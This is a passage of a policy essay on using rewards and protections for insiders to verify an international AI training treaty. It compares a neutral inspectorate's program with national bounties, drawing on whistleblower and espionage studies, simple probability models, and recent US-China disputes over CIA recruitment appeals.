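The later draft's consensus rule could let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. Under majority voting, no single member could do that, as long as the council had more than two members. The accused country could still reject inspectors it disliked, although the inspectorate is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors ready.

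The 24-hour delay is harder to defend. Guards at the gate can stop a truck full of chips, but by the time inspectors arrived the next day, the machines the engineer described would probably be back at lawful work. The inspectors would need to know in advance which logs and schedules to ask for, which an insider could tell them.

*Article X* also protects people who report to "the ISIA or a Party", meaning the inspectorate or any country that has joined the treaty. An engineer who reported a violation to a rival government that had joined would therefore have the same protection as one who went to the inspectors. A national reward for evidence of violations could operate under the treaty's protection too, provided that the informant handed over credible information about a violation and not, say, model weights.

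The later draft creates a further danger for people who report to the neutral technical body, because Washington and Beijing would both receive everything it learns. On a plain reading, a report from an engineer in China would go to Beijing, and only the rule on protecting identities would keep the engineer's name out of it. The book's version of *Article X* does not require this sharing. To persuade people to risk prison, an inspectorate would have to promise that the accused government would not see raw reports.

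### Routine visits and narrow disclosures

*Article X* leaves open how an employee under surveillance can reach the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose routine visits, for which the employer would send staff to a nearby office. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could identify the informant by the length of the conversation. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, too many to interview them all, so the inspectors would concentrate on the staff most likely to know something.

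A cheating state would try to keep those people away from the inspectors, perhaps by leaving them off the list or sending impostors in their place. The inspectors could look at publications and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their job requires, and compare a team's size with what is normal for its work. Each impostor would also be one more person who could reveal the deception.

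The declaration that employees check may include training code that the inspectors have no right to see. The working paper suggests a low-tech arrangement:

1. The company loads the declaration onto a personal computer.
2. The employee reads the relevant part while a company representative and an inspector both supervise from places where they can't see the screen or keyboard. The company can't watch the employee's reactions to particular lines, and the inspector can't read the code.
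3. The inspector takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. It confirms that the company showed the employee the same declaration it made elsewhere.

The engineer could then say privately that the declared schedule omits a job, without handing over a line of code.

The agreed limits on disclosure would also cover what inspectors may ask or tell employees. If an inspector pressed an employee for trade secrets, the employee could tell the employer, who could then complain. This protects against misuse by the inspectorate better than any safeguard a rival government could credibly offer, since nobody outside an intelligence service can check what its officers ask. The drawback is that an employer entitled to hear about improper questions has an excuse to interrogate staff after every visit.

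Beri and Baker take the worry about false tips seriously but conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the disadvantages. Baker and colleagues would pay only for confirmed reports, which could leave an honest engineer unpaid. Szilard would instead have made the accused government pay unless it could show that the report was false. His rule would reward clever liars, since it is hard to prove that something never happened.

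If the treaty required data centers to keep records of their work, an AI inspectorate could count missing records for the weeks named in a tip as confirmation of the tip. An honest operator could defeat a false claim by producing its records.

### Why a state might help

Baker and colleagues think that governments may see a formal whistleblower program as legitimate, though they would never see espionage that way. Governments might therefore take steps that others can verify, such as letting employees speak to inspectors in private. This is the central claim in favor of the inspectorate. It is untested, but there are reasons to believe it.

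Szilard's reason is that no great power can be held to a treaty against its will. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could each leave a disarmament agreement, so any of them that wanted it to last would have to convince the others that it was not cheating. On this view, a government helps its citizens report violations so that other governments will take an absence of reports as evidence that it is complying. He did not think foreign inspectors could provide that assurance, because even an unlimited number of them would not find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide.

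Szilard applied the same reasoning to people who looked much like spies. Once disarmament was nearly complete, the United States might let other nations hire Americans as plainclothes inspectors, whose identities it would not know and whom it could not arrest. Szilard argued that, unlike spies, these inspectors would serve the United States as well as a foreign government, because they would help to show that it was keeping its word. They would register with the international commission, which would give the US government a few names at random each year so that the FBI could check whether those people were doing anything besides inspecting.

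Szilard's proposal is extreme, but his inspectors have the three things that make their work legitimate: the host government's permission, a limited task, and a neutral body that makes sure they keep to it. A national reward for foreign AI insiders has none of these, although a government could limit the task on its own.

The argument works best for a government that intends to comply. A government that intends to cheat could send only people it trusts to the inspectors' office, but it would have to keep the relevant specialists away without leaving an obvious gap in the staff list, and everyone it sent would have to keep to the story on every visit. Refusing to take part would be worse for it. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation other states may presume that an uncooperative government is hiding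 something. By contrast, when a government arrests a person who has answered a foreign reward offer, it looks like any state that has caught a spy, and other countries learn very little about whether it was cheating.

Portnoy thought that governments that freely enter an agreement should let others check that it is working, but he warned that international politics often does not follow this logic. His caution seems right. The program's legitimacy would make it easier for a government to help but would not oblige it to. It is also unclear whether the major AI powers would consent to such a program at all.

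### Where the money would come from

An inspectorate could pay from its members' contributions, as Clark and Sohn's plan implies, or from the violators, as the SEC does.

Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* goes further. The website promotes "fine-insured bounties", under which anyone caught doing forbidden AI work would owe an enormous fine to the person who reported it. Developers would need insurance against the fines, and insurers would charge riskier developers more. The site describes three versions: a global treaty, a coalition of willing countries, and a single superpower that applies its own law to anyone who does business with its citizens. The site concedes that the superpower version would be risky. That version would also bring back the problem of one government paying people to inform on another country's projects.

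Fines work for the SEC because American courts can make companies pay. They could work under an AI treaty when a company had deceived its own government, since the government would be willing to collect. If the government itself was behind the hidden training job, nobody could easily make it pay. Szilard's deposit has the same weakness, but the parties could remove it by paying into a fund when they joined, before anyone had been accused. In his story, nations similarly pay part of what they save on weapons into a fund, which compensates countries for money they lose by imposing sanctions on a violator.

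Rewards need not be large compared with the cost of the AI chips involved. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a cluster of 4,000 chips would cost about $125 million, and a $10 million reward would be about 8% of that.

Rewards on that scale may well be necessary. Beri and Baker cite a 2016 model by Givati in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer stands to gain and what the informant stands to lose by reporting. They think both are especially high in AI, where a whistleblower may give up a very lucrative career and face a wrongdoer with strong reasons to retaliate. If an inspectorate paid only expenses, as Rotblat would have preferred, the whistleblower would bear nearly all of those losses.

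### Loyalty and treason

Almost as soon as the idea of rewarding people who report treaty violations appeared, critics objected that it conflicts with the way nations define loyalty and treason. *International Inspection* (1959), an article in the journal *International Organization*, notes this conflict. It attributes the reward idea to Melman, although the page it cites proposes a duty to report and does not mention money. Payment strengthens the objection, because a person who reports out of conscience is easier to defend than one who collects a million dollars. But even an unpaid report can be a crime if the hidden program is a state secret.

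Rotblat replied that a treaty can change what the law counts as disloyal. If national law made reporting a duty, concealing a secret weapons program would be an offense, and telling an international body about it would no longer be treason. He did not think such laws should be hard to pass, since they would only support an agreement the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. He answered the complaint that this would infringe sovereignty by saying that every treaty does, and that Britain had accepted the precedence of European Community law when it signed the Treaty of Rome. Bohn wanted the treaty to require laws against both violating it and hiding a violation, and to treat a government's failure to publicize those laws as a major violation.

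There is some evidence that the public would accept such a duty. Melman's study included a 1958 poll in six countries that asked whether, if a world inspection organization existed, everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons or missiles. Support ranged from 54% in Britain to 86% in West Germany. The poll also asked whether people would themselves report "someone" who was secretly making forbidden weapons. Portnoy noted that it was unclear how many of them imagined this might be their own government, so the poll is weaker evidence than it looks.

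Changing the law would help the engineer if the courts are independent and the violator is a company or a rogue agency, but much less if the violator is the government. A government that had passed the reporting law and signed the treaty would still control the police, and it could charge the engineer with tax fraud or corruption without mentioning the report. Portnoy added that changing the law could not remove the fear of informal repression, or of being shunned by colleagues and neighbors. He thought the international authority could informally spot-check how people who reported were being treated. Szilard's six-monthly visits would do this more systematically, and if an informant missed one, the other parties would have a reason to ask questions.

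## Which offer an insider would answer

The engineer who has seen both offers has to decide whether either is worth the danger. A simple model compares what the engineer expects to gain by reporting with what the engineer expects to lose, and predicts a report if the gains are larger:

q × R + A + M > c × P

R is the reward, and q is the chance that the payer delivers it. A is the value of asylum to the engineer's family, and M is the moral value the engineer places on reporting. The chance that the engineer's own government finds out is c, and P is the penalty if it does. All amounts are in dollars, even though prison and conscience have no market price, so the model is useful mainly for showing where the two offers differ.

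The amounts below are illustrative and apply if the engineer's government has accepted a treaty that makes reports to the inspectorate legal but still treats answering a rival's advertisement as treason.

| | Rival's national reward | Treaty-body reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (R) | $10 million | $2 million |
| Chance of payment (q) | 20% | 20% |
| Expected reward (q × R) | $2 million | $0.4 million |
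| Asylum (A) | $0.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Moral worth (M) | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Expected gain | $3 million | $2.7 million |
| Chance of discovery (c) | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty (P) | $50 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss (c × P) | $5 million | $2 million |
| Decision | Stay silent | Report |

The rival offers five times as much money as the inspectorate but gets no report. To get one, it would have to offer more than $20 million, the ceiling of the American offer on Iran's nuclear program. The engineer could disclose the same facts to either. But a report to the inspectorate holds the engineer's country to a promise it made, while a report to the rival also helps a competitor, so M is lower and P is higher for the rival's offer. The penalty for reporting to the inspectorate, in the right-hand column, is still large because a government can punish an informant on a pretext.

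Legal protection matters more in this example than who pays. If the engineer's government treated both reports as treason, the expected loss would be $5 million either way and the engineer would stay silent. If the treaty protected reports to any country that had joined, as *Article X* would, the expected loss would be $2 million either way and the rival's offer would be slightly better. Safer contact matters too. If reporting were still treason but routine visits to the inspectors halved the chance of discovery, the expected loss would fall to $2.5 million and the engineer would report to them.

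A 20% chance of payment may be too high an estimate. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 whistleblowers, or roughly one for every 530 tips. An engineer with dates and chip counts would have much better odds than the average tipster, but can't know how much better, especially if the payer waits for independent confirmation.

### Why whistleblowers report

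The results in the right-hand column depend mostly on the moral term, and there is some evidence that this term is large in real cases. Beri and Baker drew a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that works with whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, working from interviews and news reports, and left a field blank if they were unsure. Many of their results are therefore ranges, where the low figure counts only the clear cases and the high figure adds the unclear ones.

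At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons for reporting. Money was a motive in 27% of cases and a grudge in at least 33%. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and was not an insider.

The figure for money probably understates what a reward could do, because only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them. But conscience also seems to matter when money is on offer. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had sued drug companies under an American law that gives whistleblowers 15–25% of the money recovered. The top three motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. People like to describe themselves this way, so their answers should be discounted somewhat.

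Payment could also weaken the moral motive, though Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. In the model, raising the inspectorate's reward from $2 million to $5 million adds $0.6 million to the expected gain. If the larger sum made the report feel like a sale and cut its moral worth by $0.7 million, the engineer would be less likely to report. Raising a rival's reward would have less of this effect, since the moral worth of reporting to a rival is already low.

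The moral motive to report may be unusually strong in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that people working on a secret training run may worry about the danger. Such people would have a reason to stop the run, but might hesitate to tell a rival that could use the information to build the same system sooner.

Fear of the consequences weighed against these motives, and it was often justified. Of the whistleblowers, 57–67% faced retaliation and 43–57% suffered harm to their careers because they reported. Four received death threats. At least 43% had feared retaliation, at least 47% had felt social pressure, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on the report. All of these people reported anyway, so the fears of those who stayed silent were probably worse.

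Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their own organization, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern. It somewhat favors an inspectorate, which is an outside party that the engineer need not regard as an enemy. However, an engineer who first complains to a manager may alert the people behind the hidden training run. The report may also come too late. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a forbidden training run could be over in a few months.

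It would be a mistake to read these percentages as forecasts for AI insiders:

- The sample contains only successful whistleblowers, so it can't show what distinguishes them from colleagues who kept quiet.
- It favors famous cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, and Beri and Baker attribute this mostly to the way they drew the sample and to psychological distress.
- About 73% of the cases took place in the United States, and few involved a foreign recipient.

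The last limitation is the most serious for comparing the two offers. Most of these people risked their jobs, and some risked their freedom, but hardly any had to decide whether to help another country.

### Why people spy for foreign governments

The closest evidence on that decision comes from espionage cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. Money was the strongest motive for 37% of these 67, and loyalty to another country or cause for 35%. Counting secondary motives, money played a part for 55%, about twice the share among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* similarly reports that more than half of the 70 people in a 2026 Swedish Defence Research Agency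 study, all convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024, had received money.

This suggests that a rival's offer would attract people more interested in money, and perhaps less interested in the treaty, than an inspectorate's would. The comparison is imperfect because spies can usually expect payment and most of the whistleblowers could not. Still, a payer that wants reliable reports about violations would probably prefer people like the whistleblowers.

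Some of Herbig's findings support advertising for volunteers. About 60% of the recent group, those who began in 1990 or later, volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. But of that group, volunteers and recruits together, 68% were never paid and only 4% avoided a prison sentence. Across the whole period, about half of the unpaid were caught before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted out of conviction and hadn't asked for money. Three-quarters of the recent group passed on information, so someone can succeed in delivering a report and still go to prison.

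Herbig could study only people whose cases became public, so the data can't be used to estimate c, the chance of discovery. Tom Røseth, an intelligence researcher at the Norwegian Defence University College, told Science Norway that the convicted spies in Europe are only a small part of the total. The choice of subjects also leaves out the people whose reports would be most useful under a treaty. *Psychology of Espionage* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, acknowledges that a few heroic people spy because they feel morally compelled to, but concentrates on self-interested spies. A Chinese engineer who reported a dangerous training run to Washington might well be one of those few. The American and Swedish studies are of little help in understanding such a person, since most of their subjects were spying on Western countries.

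One of Herbig's cases shows how much the recipient's identity can matter. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secret documents about arms sales to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who paid him in cash and covered his gambling trips. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, a US partner, but it was going to China. Intelligence officers call this a false flag, and it works because some people will help a friendly country but not a hostile one.

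Impersonation could also harm an AI inspectorate. A rival's intelligence service could pose as the inspectors to get an engineer to reveal more than evidence of a violation. To catch disloyal staff, the engineer's own security service could pose as either the inspectorate or a government offering a bounty. It is much harder to impersonate inspectors who meet employees regularly in a known building than to fake an advertisement with a web address.

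### The odds that someone reports

One report is enough to expose a violation, provided that the payer believes it. For n insiders who each have an independent chance p of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Not counting Microsoft staff, GPT-4's credits list 287 people, 85 of them core contributors. If each person independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 18% for 20 people, 57% for 85 and 94% for 287.

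GPT-4 dates from 2023, and some newer models have much longer contributor lists. Baker and colleagues count 222 core contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 529 in all, which would put the chance at about 89% for the core group and 99.5% for the full list. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) paper has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Someone who tested a model's Spanish might never learn how much computing its training used, so fewer people could recognize a violation than are named on any of these lists.

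Chinese developers publish names too. DeepSeek lists its research and engineering staff and puts an asterisk beside anyone who has left. At least two people listed without an asterisk in *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) had one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026). Former employees keep what they know, and their old employer can't watch them as closely. A hidden project would publish no list, but people would leave it too.

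The figure of 1% may be far too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used almost the same formula to estimate how long large conspiracies can last. His three test cases were American secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backward to the chance that any one person would expose it in a year. The results ran from about 0.0004% for the surveillance program to 0.0245% for the FBI. At the FBI rate, a secret known to 287 people would have about a 7% chance of coming out in a year.

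Grimes meant these figures as lower bounds, and he counted far more people than could have known the secrets. His FBI estimate used a forensic staff of 500. If only the 28 agents directly involved in the flawed hair analysis are counted, his formula gives about 0.4% a year, much closer to 1%. But his sample includes only secrets that were exposed, and all three cases come from a country with a free press. A realistic p for a security-conscious state could be well below 1%, and a large reward might only raise it to 1%.

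A government can't undo the risk of exposure by breaking up the team after the job is finished. In a correction to his 2016 paper, published later that year, Grimes accepted that the cumulative chance of exposure never falls. He had first calculated that it would eventually fall as the people who knew a secret died or left.

### Why insiders do not decide independently

The formula assumes that people decide independently, so it can overstate the chance of a report from a large staff. One arrest can frighten a whole laboratory, and one accident can persuade many people that the project is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is too loyal or frightened to report, and a 50% chance that each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 287 people falls from 94% to about 50%. For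 20 people it barely changes, from 18% to 17%.

Colleagues also influence each other directly. About a third of the people in the Swedish study had acted with others, such as partners or colleagues, according to Nordic Defence Sector. If two friends would only report together, the formula counts them as one person.

People may also wait for someone else to act. In an experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, 2019), one player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and only that player and one or two insiders knew its size. An insider could pay a small amount to tell the other players. Close to 60% did so when nobody else could. The share fell to 20% when there was a second insider and telling brought no financial gain. If two such insiders decided independently, the chance that at least one of them told would be 36%, still lower than with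 one insider. The share did not fall when telling was in the insider's financial interest. This is a good argument for rewards, whoever pays them, although laboratory players face no risk as serious as prison.

Economists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if one member bears a cost. In the standard solution, each person volunteers just often enough to leave the others indifferent between volunteering and waiting. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is 4% in a pair but about 18% in a group of 20. On this theory, adding insiders makes a report less likely.

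Experiments are more encouraging. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker (2019), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 and found that the individual rate neither rose nor fell steadily with group size. A larger n probably helps, though by less than the formula implies. Paying only the first useful informant would give people another reason not to wait.

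Confirmation may also depend on colleagues. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models reporting in Britain's National Health Service as a game between a whistleblower, managers and a group of colleagues. In the model, protecting whistleblowers' jobs can produce more reports without increasing the share that investigators confirm. Ercole's remedies include an amnesty for colleagues, who may fear incriminating themselves. This is theory, but it fits the engineer's situation well, because the people who could back up the story of the hidden training job also helped to run it. A treaty could require every party to grant them amnesty, while a rival government could protect only those who escaped abroad.

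### When fewer people know

If a state limited a secret to 20 people instead of 287, each would need about a 13% chance of reporting, instead of 1%, to keep the chance of at least one report at 94%. But they would probably be less likely to report than members of the larger group, since the state would choose the people it trusts most. Baker and colleagues doubt that money, protection and pro-whistleblower norms would necessarily overcome a major effort to divide up knowledge and secure employees' loyalty.

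Some ways of cheating need more people than others. According to one interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because software enforces an approval process and engineers test the chips for anomalies. Training spread across many small sites would escape some monitoring of data centers, but Baker and colleagues think an extremely scattered network would probably involve many accomplices.

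Automation reduces the chance of a report, since AI systems already do much of the coding that once required large teams. If a project that once needed 287 people needed only 40, the chance of a report at p = 1% would fall to about 33%. The people who remained might also be worse witnesses, since maintenance workers may not know what the chips are computing, and a leader who ordered the violation has the least reason to expose it.

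Either payer could offer larger rewards to this smaller group of overseers and cluster managers, and an inspectorate could also concentrate its visits on them. A $10 million reward for each of 40 people would cost at most $400 million, and it is unlikely that all of them would report and be paid in full.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest an agreement that models must not help anyone violate international treaties, which verifiers could check by re-running part of a model's training. A government planning to cheat could remove the behavior or never install it. But it would need people to do that, and any of them could report the cheating.

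## Whether a rival would read a national offer as spying

In the example above, the rival's larger reward goes unclaimed partly because the engineer's government treats responding to it as treason. Supporters of national rewards can argue that a government need not do so. An offer limited to treaty violations pays only for evidence that the rival has broken the treaty, so a rival that complies has little to fear. Spy recruiters want secrets the rival is entitled to keep, and usually a source who will keep supplying them.

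Critics reply that the target government can't tell a bounty offer from spying. In both cases a foreign government advertises, and someone with a duty of secrecy makes contact through an encrypted channel and receives money or a visa. Even if the published terms are narrow, the target government can't hear what an officer asks and has no reason to trust the officer to ask only about treaty violations.

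No government has publicly offered a rival's AI staff money for evidence of treaty violations, so there is no direct test of whether the rival would see such an offer as spying. The nearest evidence is the CIA's public appeals to Chinese citizens and Beijing's replies. The CIA was openly asking for secrets, outside any treaty, so this is only indirect evidence of how China would treat a limited offer under an agreement it had signed.

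### What the CIA asked for and how Beijing replied

In October 2024 the CIA began publishing instructions for contacting it securely from China, Iran and North Korea, citing its earlier success with Russians, according to Daily Sabah's *CIA releases Mandarin videos to lure Chinese officials into spying*. On May 1, 2025 it released two Mandarin-language videos inviting disgruntled officials to get in touch. The videos drew more than five million views on YouTube and X in their first day, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said they were "aimed at recruiting Chinese officials to steal secrets".

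Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the CIA's videos a "naked political provocation" and accused the United States of luring Chinese personnel to surrender, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing slams CIA recruitment ads as ‘naked political provocation’* (2025). His reply is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a narrower offer, because Ratcliffe had described the videos as recruitment and set no limit on the secrets he wanted.

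The next appeal, on February 12, 2026, was mainly for military officers. In the video, a fictional officer loses faith in his leaders and contacts the CIA from a laptop in his car. But according to TRT World's *China vows countermeasures after CIA recruitment clip* (2026), the CIA used the accompanying text to ask for information about senior leaders and the armed forces, and to invite messages from anyone working in intelligence, diplomacy, economics, science or advanced technology, or dealing with people who did. Lin replied that China would take "all necessary measures" against infiltration and sabotage by foreign forces, but did not say what the measures would be.

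This appeal already covers the engineer with the hidden training job, who works in advanced technology. If the United States added a narrow reward for reporting AI violations while its broader appeal was still open, Chinese security officials could reasonably suspect that anyone who claimed the reward would then be questioned about the other subjects the appeal covers.

On September 8, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, made the suspicion easier to justify. He told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that competition with China called for different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. According to a Greek news report, Νιάκα's *Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο* (2026), he regarded Chinese companies as legitimate targets, especially in strategic industries such as AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, and American officials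 justified this by saying that China separates state and business much less clearly. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, describes his reasoning as being that what these companies know can count as intelligence because the two countries compete economically.

Before Ellis's speech, CIA officials under President Biden were already putting resources into collecting information on Chinese AI companies, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The newspaper added that the United States had once avoided gathering detailed commercial information outside the defense industry. David Cohen, the deputy director at the time, openly acknowledged that the agency was investing and reorganizing to collect intelligence on Chinese advances. Global Times still described Ellis's remarks as unusually blunt and quoted The New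 York Times as calling them "rare".

China's Ministry of Commerce answered three days later, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). A spokesperson demanded that the United States stop spying on Chinese companies and said China would punish illegal acts under laws such as its Counter-Espionage Law. The spokesperson also said China's advances in AI were the work of its own researchers and "by no means prey" for American intelligence agencies.

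In the most relevant part of its reply, the ministry accused Washington of ignoring its own limits. The ministry's full statement in Chinese points out that a 2014 US presidential directive forbade collecting foreign companies' commercial information or trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage, and that a 2022 executive order confirmed the restriction.

The accusation is legally weaker than it sounds. Both documents cover signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, while Ellis was talking about intelligence collection more broadly. Both also allow the government to collect commercial information to protect national security, which is how the CIA would describe its interest in Chinese AI. But helping American companies keep their technological lead, which Ellis had told Axios in 2025 was a priority, is uncomfortably close to the purpose the directive ruled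 out.

A rival deciding whether to trust a limited reward would probably care less about the legal argument than about who settles it. American officials wrote and interpret the limit on commercial spying, mostly in secret. If one government alone promised to ask AI insiders only about treaty violations, its own officials would likewise write and interpret that limit, mostly in secret.

Supporters can take some comfort that both powers already expect to be spied on. After a May 2026 summit in Beijing, President Trump told reporters "We spy like hell on them, too", according to the Latin Times. He said Xi Jinping had raised American cyberattacks on China in their talks. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) noted that Trump's account seemed to suggest some acknowledgment on the Chinese side too, although Chinese officials routinely deny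 such activity.

The summit took place three months after the video for military officers. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported that Ellis's remarks also raised tensions before a planned leaders' meeting. But on September 28, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the country was willing to keep communicating with the United States about AI. Beijing can evidently call something espionage and keep talking, but the engineer would still face the Counter-Espionage Law, however well the talks were going.

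### The same offer in reverse

A simple way to judge an offer is to ask how the government making it would react if a rival made the same offer to that government's own people. The United States has shown fairly clearly how it would react in its response to Chinese approaches.

On June 10, 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites that American officials linked to Chinese intelligence. According to the Justice Department, the operators had been setting up fake consulting companies since November 2023 and advertising vague jobs, such as "Senior Analyst", on hiring platforms. They targeted current and former holders of security clearances. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, paid well for research reports, moved conversations to encrypted apps and pressed candidates for "insider" information. The government alleges a conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and money laundering.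 The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved.

Some of the people they approached helped to expose them. An FBI official told the Associated Press that much of the information came from recruits who thought something was wrong, for instance because they were paid in cryptocurrency (Tucker, 2026, *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*). A week earlier, the FBI and the security services of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had jointly warned about Chinese recruitment through sites such as LinkedIn, in a notice they called unprecedented (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat*).

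The two governments have made similar complaints. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said the websites showed how foreign actors use easy money to lure Americans into revealing information they have a duty to protect. Lin had complained in 2025 that the CIA was luring Chinese officials.

The comparison is unfair to national rewards in one respect, because the fake companies hid who was paying and their targets may not have known they were dealing with a foreign government. A published reward would be open about the payer and involve no stolen identities, so much of the American case against the websites would not apply to it. A rival could still complain that a foreign government was paying people to break a duty of secrecy, which American prosecutors treat as a crime on its own. In 2025 they charged two people who had allegedly helped to deliver cash for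 national security information and to find recruits in the US military for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, according to the Justice Department.

China's talent programs are a better test of an open offer. The government launched its Thousand Talents Program in 2008 and publicly invited scientists abroad to bring their research to China. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the American technology policy institute ITIF, nevertheless calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the program. It links the program's recruitment to two people convicted of stealing trade secrets, one employed at General Electric and the other at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. The Justice Department also brought many cases against academics who took part. A public invitation with a lawful purpose did not protect these scientists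 from suspicion, and the suspicion was sometimes justified.

The United States is at least as sensitive about AI. In 2024 it indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House has also accused Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Beijing rejected a later American advisory on distillation as a smear, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported. Since Washington objects even to distillation, it would be unlikely to ignore a rival's payment to someone who develops the models.

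Suppose China's Ministry of State Security offered $10 million and a new home to any engineer in California who could show that an American company had trained a model past the treaty's limit. Even if the offer excluded code and model weights, American officials would almost certainly warn engineers against replying and investigate those who did. They would have legal grounds, because a training schedule can be a trade secret. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who discloses a trade secret without permission, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, can go to prison for up to 15 years. A 2016 law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a crime, but only if they go to an American official or a lawyer. It does not mention foreign governments or international inspectorates.

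American officials who wanted China to tolerate a limited reward would therefore be asking for something their own country does not now allow. A limited reward may still differ from recruitment, but a government whose insiders are offered one has good reasons to treat it as recruitment until it can see evidence of the difference for itself.

### What could separate a reward from recruitment

Five features could do this. They differ a good deal in how much a rival could check.

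| Feature | Reward for verification | Recruitment | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sought | The site, chips, dates and rough size of a suspected violation | Anything useful, including model weights, code and colleagues' names | The published terms, but not what officers ask in private |
| Recipient | The treaty's inspectorate, perhaps along with the paying government | The paying government alone | Whether the inspectorate received a report, but not whether the government received more |
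| Agency running it | An office with no intelligence role | An intelligence service | Who advertises and who has legal authority, but not who reads the tips |
| Reciprocity | Insiders on both sides may lawfully answer the other's offer | Each side punishes its own people for answering | Most of it, from laws and court cases |
| Unrelated secrets | Staff must refuse or destroy them | Officers keep them | The published rules, but not whether staff obey them without an outside audit |

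The published terms are the part of a national offer that a rival can check most easily, but the country making the offer can also easily ignore them. Terms limited to treaty violations would look very different from the CIA's appeal to anyone in advanced technology. Even so, an officer who has an engineer on a secure line can ask about other subjects, and an engineer hoping for asylum may not feel free to refuse.

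A rival could test how officers behave in private by sending in false informants, whom intelligence officers call dangles. A loyal engineer would answer the advertisement, describe an invented violation and then offer to bring model weights as well. If the paying government accepted, the rival would have evidence that it did not keep to the limit. If, to take an invented figure, officers accepted one in five such offers, ten independent tests would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching them at least once. Experienced officers would sometimes recognize a dangle and refuse the weights for that reason, so a run of refusals would be weak evidence of honesty. The tests would also fill the program with false reports, and honest reports would have to compete with them.

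People judge an offer partly by the past of the agency making it. When the CIA appealed for recruits in Cuba in October 2026, the deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, attacked the agency itself as an organization of state terrorism, according to CGTN's *Cuba slams CIA's record following US recruitment appeal* (2026). An arms-control office in a foreign ministry would be a less obvious target, but it might not be very separate from the intelligence agencies. The ministry would want their help to check what informants told it, and the 1955 atomic rewards act draws its money from intelligence funds. Rivals would notice that funding because American statutes are public.

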